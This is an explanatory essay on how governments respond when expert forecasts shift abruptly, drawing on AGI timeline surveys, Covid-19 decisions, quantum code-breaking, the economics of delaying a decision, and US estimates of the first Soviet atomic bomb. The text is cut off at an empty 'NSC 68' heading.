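# How policy institutions respond when expert forecasts of a technology shift abruptly

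## What counts as an abrupt forecast shift, and what counts as a response?

Governments plan for new technologies and hazards partly by using expert forecasts, such as how many missiles a rival will have in five years, how many people an epidemic will infect, or when a quantum computer will be able to break today's codes. Most of these forecasts change slowly, but occasionally experts revise one by years, or by a factor of ten, within months. Officials then find that their budgets and laws are based on a forecast experts no longer hold. Some governments have waited for years to respond, while others have spent heavily against a threat that then shrank. The cases come from Cold War weapons, pandemics, climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts and does not easily shift back), quantum code-breaking and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

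The terms "forecast shift" and "response" need careful definition, because a forecast can seem to move when only the question has changed, and a government can seem to respond when a minister has only given a speech.

### What experts forecast

An expert forecast is a judgement, by people who know the subject, about whether or when something will happen, or how bad it will be. Researchers can collect these judgements by surveying specialists. Platforms such as Metaculus pool probability estimates from large numbers of people, many of them generalists. Modellers calculate forecasts from measurable quantities and stated assumptions. Agencies and advisory committees issue official estimates, which often draw on surveys and models.

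Each form of forecast has its own weaknesses. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). They point out that surveyed specialists know the technology but have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Crowd platforms react faster to news and do well on short-term questions, but they need checkable criteria, which are usually easier to achieve than the outcome people worry about. A forecasting model's answer is only as good as its assumptions, though readers can at least examine them.

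Official estimates may not be predictions. In early 2020, the UK's four governments had a "reasonable worst case" in which Covid-19 infected up to 80% of the population, according to Hallett's *Module 2 Report* (2025), from the official inquiry she chairs. Planners use a worst case to decide how much hospital capacity they need. Anyone who compares a worst case with another body's central estimate will see a disagreement that may not exist.

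A forecast is a spread of possibilities, and a single date is only a summary of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI specialists. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% lowers the chance to about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though these figures are approximate because medians taken across people do not strictly multiply. A ministry that needs thirteen years to prepare should care more about the 20% chance by 2039 than about the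 headline date of 2050.

Comparing different summary statistics can also misstate the size of a shift. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year falls before its median, the date with even odds on either side. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from a small group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, corrects several newspapers that made this mistake. They compared the most likely year in the group's old forecast with a median from its new one, and so overstated how far the group had pushed back its dates.

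### Nearer, likelier or worse

A forecast revision is the change in an event's predicted date, probability or size when a new expert forecast replaces an old one. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a virus may spread as fast as modellers expected but kill ten times the expected share of the people it infects.

The same forecast shift can often be expressed as a change in probability or a change in date. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040; in early 2020 he gave it 40%. The AI Futures Project tentatively translates this into a median that moved from 2070 to 2050. Twenty years sounds like a much bigger change than ten percentage points, so how large the shift seems to a minister depends heavily on which version they see.

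A change in expected severity is easier to isolate when the question fixes the date. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity ranks 8. Experts who answered both times revised their forecasts modestly upward. Their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who thought a "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

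### When only the question moves

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked what looks like one question in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

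The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks and the dates should therefore be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken adoption into account, although the questionnaire told them not to. Sarma and colleagues likewise describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

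The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Respondents who named the year when the chance for tasks would reach 50% gave dates that averaged 17 years away, while the estimate from those who gave probabilities for fixed years was 34 years. An official who saw the occupations figure one year and the tasks figure the next would conclude that AI was suddenly seven decades closer, even though no respondent had changed their mind.

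Comparisons between surveys carry the same risk. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted machines as human-level once they could beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while a 2016 survey had required every task. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an aggregate forecast may also move only because different people are forecasting. Grace and colleagues checked for this when they widened their sample from two publication venues to six, and found no notable effect.

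A changed forecast is therefore a genuine revision only if both surveys asked comparable people the same question in the same format and summarised the answers with the same statistic. The 13-year change in the tasks date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys meets that test. It was also abrupt, since the date had moved by only one year in the previous six. "Abrupt" has no natural threshold, but a workable one is a change of years, or of a factor of ten, within months, because few governments can rewrite a budget or a statute faster than that.

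Forecast dates can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Security officials have to watch the earlier date, while labour ministries may have until the later one to respond.

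### From forecaster to agency

A forecast can protect people only if an agency acts on it, and several groups handle it before that happens. Its producers choose the question and the publication date. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in autumn 2023 and released the results in January 2024. The journal version appeared in October 2025, so a department that waited for peer review would have been reading opinions that were two years old.

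Advisers then reduce the spread to something a busy person can use. They can drop the tails, or pick the scenario that suits the department. They may also pass on a bare probability. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, because a minister cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether any particular action would change it. Advisers also need clear objectives from ministers. Hallett praises the speed and quality of the UK's scientific advisory group during the pandemic, but finds that the government never gave it clearly stated objectives.

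Decision-makers need to know how prepared they are as well as how serious the threat is, and their information about preparedness can be less reliable than the forecast. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the prime minister's office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that its top civil servant did not correct it. Better epidemiology would not have fixed this. Ministers can also delay, as in February 2020, which Hallett, the inquiry's chair, calls "a lost month".

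Legislatures supply money and legal powers, and can delay them or attach conditions. Governments in a hurry try to bypass the legislature. The UK government imposed its Covid restrictions under existing public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, its general emergency statute. Hallett judges that this allowed rapid action but fragmented decisions and weakened parliamentary scrutiny.

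Implementing agencies are the last to respond, and they have to hire, buy, test and build. The UK was the first country to begin vaccinating against Covid-19, in December 2020, but its governments still imposed another lockdown the next month because the programme needed time to take effect.

Two officials can accept the same forecast and respond differently because they weigh the harms differently or have different budgets, so a weak response alone is not evidence that someone misread the forecast.

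### Speeches, money, rules and working measures

Governments can respond to a revised forecast with a speech, a budget line, a binding rule or a measure in operation, and news reports tend to call all of these "action". A speech usually commits a government to little, but it can sometimes work as policy. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the political scientist Maor counts the promise itself as successful policy. Promises can work in financial markets because investors can act on them the same day, but they have no direct effect on a virus.

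A budget line is a firmer response, but it sets a limit on spending and doesn't guarantee a result. The US Congress authorised $700 billion for the banking crisis within a month of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy and later cut the sum to $475 billion. A binding rule requires someone to act, often by a deadline many years away. A measure protects people only once it is in operation, and even then it may not protect everyone.

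Two intervals follow from this. Policy lag is the time from a forecast revision to the first binding or funded measure that answers it. Speeches do not stop the clock. Lead time is how long a measure takes from the decision to the day it protects anyone. A measure arrives in time only if

policy lag + lead time < time left before the event.

Suppose experts move their forecast of an event from 20 years away to 10. The legislature takes three years to pass a law, and replacing the vulnerable equipment takes another eight. The country would have finished nine years early under the old forecast but finishes a year late under the new one, even though officials work as fast as before. Since the time left is uncertain, the result should be stated as a probability of being late.

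A slow response can have benefits as well as harms. Hakamada and Walsh (2024) modelled central banks' slow reaction to the inflation that began in early 2021. In the model, delay made inflation worse, but it could also soften or even reverse the fall in output that prompt action would have caused, which made a recession less likely. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how one weighs the higher inflation against the benefit to output.

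### Underreaction, overreaction and hindsight

*Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) describes underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) describes overreaction as a policy whose costs exceed its benefits. Neither definition specifies whether to count the costs and benefits that officials could expect or those that actually followed, and the distinction matters greatly when forecasts are uncertain. Both should therefore be judged by what was known at the time, so that underreaction means a response that was too small or too late given that knowledge, and overreaction means one whose costs exceeded the benefits that could be expected from it. Either can be a blunder or, as *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2019)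 argues, a politician's deliberate choice.

The clause is there because people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to +3. In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were identical. The sample was tiny, but a replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias.

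The argument for the rule is that nobody can use information that does not yet exist, so it cannot make a decision better or worse. If a measure costs $4 billion and removes a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $10 billion. It is worth the money, even though it will look like waste nine times out of ten because the damage would not have happened anyway. Baron and Hershey do accept outcomes as evidence in some cases. If officials had private information, such as secret forecasts, a disaster is a reason to suspect that they had warning. Outcomes can also help people estimate probabilities more accurately next time.

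"Known at the time" should include whatever officials could have learned by asking, or ignorance becomes an excuse. Hallett's standard is close to this, since she asks whether decisions were reasonable and based on the best available information. Her verdict of "too little, too late" relies on information the governments already had in early 2020, including the worst-case figure and signs that the test-and-trace system could not cope. Her best-known figure comes from the inquiry's evidence that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. It measures the harm caused by the delay but cannot show by itself that the delay was unreasonable.

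Hindsight also affects which cases get reviewed. Governments seldom set up an inquiry into a decision that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey remark, and reviewers of a disaster mostly look for underreaction. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 articles in which *The BMJ* assessed Covid policy in three countries. Less than 1% of the text was about harm done by the measures, and no article weighed costs against benefits. These reviewers would have been unlikely to notice if governments had overreacted, though this doesn't show that any government did.

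To set a missile estimate beside a virus model, one needs the same facts about each:

- **The forecast before and after.** Who made it and when, what it put on date, probability or size, how wide the spread was, and whether the question stayed the same.
- **The first announcement.** The date on which a government or international body publicly acknowledged the new forecast, and what it promised.
- **The first binding or funded measure.** This fixes the policy lag. A token sum counts for the date, but its size has to go on record too.
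- **What then happened.** Whether the measure came into operation and how long that took, whether the event arrived, and whether the forecast moved again in the meantime.

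## How far should policy move when a forecast moves?

When experts cut a forecast from 20 years to 5, a government can go wrong by ignoring them or by rebuilding all its plans around the new number. Judging its response requires some idea of what it should have done with the information it had. Officials have to decide how far to move their own estimate of the date, and whether the new estimate changes what is worth starting this year. Often it does not, even after a large revision.

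### How much to believe

An agency usually has an estimate of its own when a new forecast arrives. If both are uncertain, the best new estimate lies between them, closer to the more precise one:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (forecast − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + forecast variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far off an estimate typically is. The weight k runs from 0 (ignoring the forecast) to 1 (adopting it).

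Suppose an agency expects some event in 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a new forecast puts it 5 years away. If the forecast's typical error is also 10 years, k is 100/200, or 0.5, and the estimate falls to 12.5 years. If the typical error is 5 years, k is 100/125, or 0.8, and the estimate falls to 8 years. So an agency may be right to move only halfway to a new forecast.

To set k, officials need to know how wrong the forecasters tend to be. Weather services can work this out from thousands of past forecasts, but no such record exists for AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Any value of k for an AGI forecast is therefore a judgement.

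Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks if they share data. Suppose ten experts each say 5 years, and each has a typical error of 10 years. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the agency's estimate should fall from 20 years to 6.4. If the experts read the same papers and use the same models, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove an error they have in common. When every pair of errors has the same correlation, a group of n experts is worth

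n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten experts are worth 1.8, and the estimate should fall only to 10.3 years. A thousand such experts are still worth slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". The problem is a live one for AI, where, according to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters and the leading companies share social networks and incentives. If five groups shorten their forecasts in the month after an impressive new model comes out, officials have mostly learned about one model.

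The formula also assumes that the new forecast and the old estimate rest on different evidence, which is often not the case. The agency may have taken its 20-year estimate from the same experts' previous forecast. If their new forecast is based on all the old evidence as well as what they have learned since, averaging the two forecasts would count the old evidence twice, and the agency should adopt the new one.

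### When to start

For a one-off decision about bad weather, the standard rule is to protect when the cost of protection is less than the probability of damage times its size. If it costs $1 million to secure a port and a hurricane would do $10 million of damage to an unsecured one, the manager should act once the chance of a strike exceeds 10%. Regnier and Harr argue in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts* that this rule leaves out the option to wait. Forecasters issue an update every six hours, and the storm may turn away in the meantime. If waiting is worth $500,000, after allowing for the higher cost of preparing in a hurry, the threshold rises to 15%.

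Most policies take years to take effect, which changes the calculation slightly. If a measure takes five years to work, starting it a year from now instead of today leaves people unprotected for one extra year, the sixth from now. The rule is to start a measure when the expected loss from one more year's delay exceeds what the delay saves.

Suppose the measure costs $1 billion and would avoid a loss of $10 billion if the event occurred. Delaying it for a year saves an expected $150 million, made up of $50 million in interest and $100 million from the 10% chance that next year's research will show the measure to be unnecessary. The government should wait if the chance of the event during that year is below 1.5%, the point at which the expected loss from delay equals the saving. If a new forecast raises the chance from 1% to 4%, the expected loss rises from $100 million to $400 million, and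 the government should start the measure now.

The rule concerns timing, so a measure can be worth its cost and still be better started later. A 1% annual chance adds up to about 26% over 30 years, so the measure would cost $1 billion and avoid an expected loss of $2.6 billion (before discounting), but waiting a year is still better. Some governments already use a simpler version of the test. Under ATAP, the Australian guidance on appraising transport projects, planners compare a project's first-year return with the discount rate, and the best time to build is the first year in which the return is higher. This test counts the interest saved by waiting but not the value of what planners might learn, which seems reasonable for a road with predictable traffic but less so for a hazard experts still disagree about.

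The table below applies the same costs and 1.5% threshold to two measures, one with a five-year lead time and one with a one-year lead time. It shows the chance that the event happens in the year a delay would leave uncovered, assuming the forecast follows a bell curve with the given standard deviation.

| Forecast of the event | Five-year measure | One-year measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years away (± 5) | 0.1%: wait | under 0.1%: wait |
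| 15 years away (± 5) | 1.3%: wait | 0.2%: wait |
| 12 years away (± 5) | 3.4%: start | 0.9%: wait |
| 2 years away (± 1) | 0.1%: too late | 34%: start at once |

Sensible policy can stay the same through many forecast revisions and then change sharply once the forecast crosses a threshold. If experts move the expected date of an event five years closer, the right policy may not change, but a further shift of three years may justify starting a billion-dollar programme. A long period of inaction followed by a sudden change is therefore not enough to show that a government was inattentive, unless we also know where its threshold was.

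In the last row, the forecast is so short that the five-year measure is useless, because the event will almost certainly happen before it works. The one-year measure, which was not worth starting in any earlier row, is now urgent. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view about the shortest credible AGI forecasts, under which many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They advise starting immediately and prioritising whatever can be done quickly. An official who doubts the two-year forecast might reasonably keep the five-year measure going as well, since it would still be useful if the event came late.

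### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have their own version of the start-or-wait rule. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace this encryption before such a machine exists, and sooner still where data has to stay secret for a long time. The reason is that an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine is available. Mosca's inequality gives the condition for having to act:

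X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the replacement takes, and Z the number of years until the machine arrives. Y is the lead time, and X makes the effective deadline earlier.

Suppose a health service must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to replace its encryption. It can wait if experts expect a computer that can break its current encryption in 20 years, but it is already late if they revise that forecast to 12. Even if it starts now, the records it sends between year two and year five, when the replacement is finished, will still be sensitive when the computer arrives.

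Mosca's inequality treats Z as a known date. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, instead assigns a probability to each arrival date and treats the replacement as a problem of when to stop waiting. The best policy is again to act once that probability crosses a threshold, which reduces to the inequality if the date is certain.

Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, also objects that the inequality gives a yes or no based on a single date, which doesn't help an organisation decide what to replace first. Shaw instead calculates the dollar cost of each further year of delay for each type of data. In an example based on a national identity system, delay in protecting registration records that must stay secret for 50 years costs about $800,000 a year in expected quantum losses, compared with $10,000 from ordinary hacking. For a banking system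 with records kept for 5 to 15 years, adding the quantum threat did not change the order of priorities. Shaw assumed the inputs from public documentation, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The arrival date of the quantum computer accounted for only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the estimated quantum losses, while the value of the data and how quickly new data replaces it accounted for 73–91%. An organisation deciding what to replace first may therefore learn more from an inventory of its own data than from a better forecast.

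### The case for waiting

Part of the saving from delay in the start-or-wait example was the value of learning more before paying. Economists call this option value, because a government that has not yet spent the money can still choose whether to spend it. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, traces the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Both papers are about damage that nobody can undo, such as paving over a wilderness. Paving, unlike preservation, cannot be reversed later, so it should require stronger justification. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook covers the same logic for investment. A firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory should want more than a small expected profit before it builds.

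Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which the option to wait reverses the usual advice. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of accumulated pollution currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, with even odds. Standard cost-benefit analysis favors acting now, because the benefits of $2.5 billion exceed the cost by $500 million. But the government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected costs and adds $1.24 billion in expected damage, so it is better by about $90 million.

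More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting here. If the damage will be either $0 or $40, with the same average, the gain from waiting rises to about $500 million. Waiting lets the government avoid a $2 billion mistake in the good case, which is a bigger mistake than before. The bad case is also worse, but the government will adopt the policy in that case whether or not it waits.

Delaying a decision has option value only if the institution learns something in the meantime. A ministry gains little beyond the interest on its unspent money if it postpones a decision without funding research, or waits for an answer that only the event itself can provide. Some things also cannot be learned by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes what people learn about a technology as time passes from what they learn by scaling it up, which may itself be dangerous and irreversible. In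 its model, the regulation with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on the technology's growth rate that the regulator adjusts over time.

### When the harm is permanent

Pindyck's example also shows that changing one assumption can reverse the case for waiting. In the original version, 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer, and with the same policy, ten years of delay adds $1.49 billion in expected damage instead of $1.24 billion. Acting now is then better by about $160 million.

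Governments generally have reason to wait if they cannot recover the money they spend, and to act early if they cannot repair the harm from waiting. Which matters more depends on the problem. Pindyck's 2006 review found that economic studies of climate change reached conflicting conclusions. Studies that left out catastrophes tended to favour slower action, mainly because investments in cutting emissions were hard to reverse. Those that included catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter policy, but the researchers had more or less assumed the catastrophes instead of deriving them from evidence.

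Even an irreversible catastrophe does not always justify acting early. Pindyck describes a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster permanently reduces welfare to zero. If pollution makes the disaster sufficiently more likely, people should pollute less. If the disaster is equally likely whatever they do, they should pollute *more*, because restraint doesn't reduce the risk and they may not live to enjoy its benefits. A harm's severity is therefore a reason for a measure only if the measure makes the harm less likely or less severe, which is easy to forget after an alarming forecast.

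The speed of learning also matters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-moving tipping risks favour early action. A forecast revision that brings a threshold closer therefore weakens the case for waiting, because it leaves less time to learn before the harm occurs.

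### The case for small steps

Governments can also move part of the way. The classic argument for this comes from a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard, which Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, discusses from the point of view of the US Federal Reserve. Brainard showed that policymakers who are unsure how strongly their policy works should use less of it than they would if they knew. If they want to minimise the average squared miss, the best dose is

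gap to close × average effect / (average effect² + variance of the effect)

If one unit of policy closes one unit of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response is 1/1.25, or 80%, of what a policymaker who knew the policy's exact effect would choose. A larger response would close more of the gap on average, but it would also magnify the effect of any error about the policy's strength.

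Brainard's result supports caution when officials are unsure of a policy's effect, because the variance in the formula is the variance of that effect. It is often used to justify caution about uncertain forecasts too, which it does not quite support. If officials know how well a policy works and are unsure only about the size of the gap, they should act in full on their best estimate. They already allowed for the forecast's unreliability when choosing k, and discounting the forecast again would count that unreliability twice.

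Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, took the result to mean that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Jefferson thinks this depends on the circumstances. Stronger action can be right when policymakers cannot put probabilities on the dangers, when inflation might become entrenched, or in a crisis. In 2008, the Federal Reserve mostly cut interest rates in stages until the financial system began to fail in September, then quickly cut them almost to zero. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, add that caution can reinforce itself. Each cautious decision makes sense if the central bank takes the public's expectations as given, but people behave differently when they expect weak responses, and the bank ends up too cautious overall.

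Small steps also require a policy measure that can be adjusted in small amounts. A central bank can change interest rates slightly and adjust them again a few weeks later, but half a flood barrier protects nobody, and a vaccine factory that opens in stages may still open too late. For such measures, the closest equivalent to a small step is a pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third choice alongside deploying and waiting. A pilot has a limited cost, lets the organisation learn things it could not learn by watching others, and leaves the larger decision open. A government could similarly design the barrier and buy the land before deciding whether to build, which would also shorten the lead time.

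### Why good forecasts should not drift

If forecasters are good, officials have no basis for acting now on an expectation that a forecast will fall again next year. Suppose experts say an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2040, but everyone can see that they will raise this to 30% next year. Then they already have the evidence for the higher number and should give it today. A good forecast should change only in response to news, and nobody can predict which way news will move it, so past revisions should not help predict the direction of the next one.

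Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) devised a test of this that follows successive forecasts of the same event. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated. Each revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction, which meant that forecasters were absorbing news too slowly.

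If each revision to a forecast has, on average, been followed by another 30% as large in the same direction, officials have a reason to go further than the latest revision. A cut of five years then implies a further cut of a year and a half, and they should plan for both. But they need a long record to establish such a pattern. If cuts and increases are equally likely, three revisions in a row will go the same way one time in four by chance, and changes in the question or the people answering it can also produce an apparent trend.

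Predicted dates can also slip when the forecast is good. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, its expected date is always about 20 years away, and every uneventful year pushes it back by one. A good forecast can therefore keep putting a technology 20 years away for decades before it arrives. It is better to test the forecast probability that the event will happen by a fixed year. That probability should fall a little in uneventful years and jump if the event occurs, and these changes should cancel out on average.

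### Policies that depend on the date and policies that do not

Officials can avoid some of these calculations by choosing measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the US research organisation RAND, distinguish such measures from policies that make sense only under particular timelines. They argue that governments should have technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a technology nobody has thought of yet. Strict near-term safety requirements, however, make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it is not. When a forecast changes, officials should only need to review policies that depend on the timeline.

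Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of measures whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is near. Supporting candidates for junior political office is more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates need time to rise to more influential positions.

A common argument for preparing early is that too little preparation would be disastrous, while too much would only waste some money. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but raise several objections. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and it can discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken far enough, the argument would also justify almost any spending, since one can always point to a catastrophe that a little more might prevent.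 These objections apply mainly to measures that restrict people, and have less force against measures such as setting up a testing laboratory.

Sarma and colleagues also think that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can demonstrably do and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it with every new forecast is expensive. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses or falling wages, though they are wary of thresholds that trigger a response automatically. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government has to build the capacity before the losses appear and decide later how much of it to use.

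## What did the United States do when its forecasts of Soviet weapons proved wrong?

Between 1946 and 1961, American intelligence agencies made two large, opposite errors about Soviet nuclear weapons. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and they later predicted hundreds of intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union had not built. The United States enlarged its nuclear forces after both errors.

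### The bomb expected in 1953

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The analysts had very little evidence and warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork". Further work moved them towards the end of that range, and by July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the projections became more precise but less accurate.

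In July 1949, an interagency committee repeated the forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, notes that on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the date.

Soviet secrecy had left the analysts with little to observe, so they estimated how much uranium ore the country had and used the American wartime project as a timetable. They also had better evidence from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported in early 1947 that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and the whole United States made only 3–5 tons of calcium a year. According to Steury, the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up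 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a June 1947 report, analysts recognised that this pointed to two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply them. They had used their ore estimate to dismiss evidence that the estimate was wrong. It was based on prewar geological surveys and left out deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946 without Western analysts' knowledge.

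According to a State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The earliest date in the estimate was still ten months too late.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date in the estimate, but the committee's chairman then read out the estimate's most probable date, which was wrong by almost four years. How surprised officials were depended on which date they had planned around. The CIA broke up the office responsible in late 1950, and Steury reports that critics cited this failure above all others.

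The United States learned of the Soviet test because it had built a detection system without waiting for the forecast date to approach. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear tests, and an interim network was operating routinely by spring 1949. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. The debris triggered the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, but those false alarms did little harm because an alert led only to more sampling and analysis. President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

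### The hydrogen bomb

The first funded response came within a month of the announcement, when Truman approved a large expansion of atomic weapons production in October. He could act quickly mainly because the plan predated the test and its paperwork was well advanced. In late July, he had asked three senior officials to review a "sharp acceleration" that the armed forces were about to propose (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*). The new plants would cost at least $300 million to build and about $60 million a year to run. Truman wanted to know whether the country needed the expansion, whether the budget could bear it and how it would affect foreign relations.

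The hydrogen bomb was a more radical step. It uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, and its power has no obvious upper limit. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had suggested it during the war, as Lewis Strauss reminded the president in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme. In a memorandum on 5 October, he urged his fellow commissioners to make an "intensive effort" to build the weapon, and he believed the memorandum had started the government's debate. Most other proposals made after the Soviet test were less drastic. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists a wider search for uranium, faster production of atomic bombs and more ways of delivering them.

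The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. However, they were not satisfied with current production of material for atomic bombs and favoured looking at some expansion. The commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that a Soviet monopoly of it "would be intolerable".

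Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He had already decided before the meeting, according to the account published by Oxford University Press.

The August test clearly affected this decision, since by January it was hard to argue that Soviet scientists were years behind. Whether the forecast error affected it is less clear. If the CIA had correctly predicted a test in 1949, the Soviet Union would still have had an atomic bomb when Truman met his advisers, and he would have had the same reason to fear a Soviet hydrogen bomb. But a correct forecast could have given him more time. The government compressed the debate into four months and kept it secret for most of that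 time, and Truman hurried the end of it because the newspapers were beginning to find out.

According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman never considered an agreement between the two governments not to test hydrogen bombs. The United States could have used the kind of monitoring that had detected the August test to check Soviet compliance. Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested something close to this, but nobody developed the idea or put it to him. The essay also cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up in time. According to the essay, York's technical argument is sound, but probably no president could have survived the political damage of waiting, and Truman chose correctly between the options he was given.

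### NSC 68

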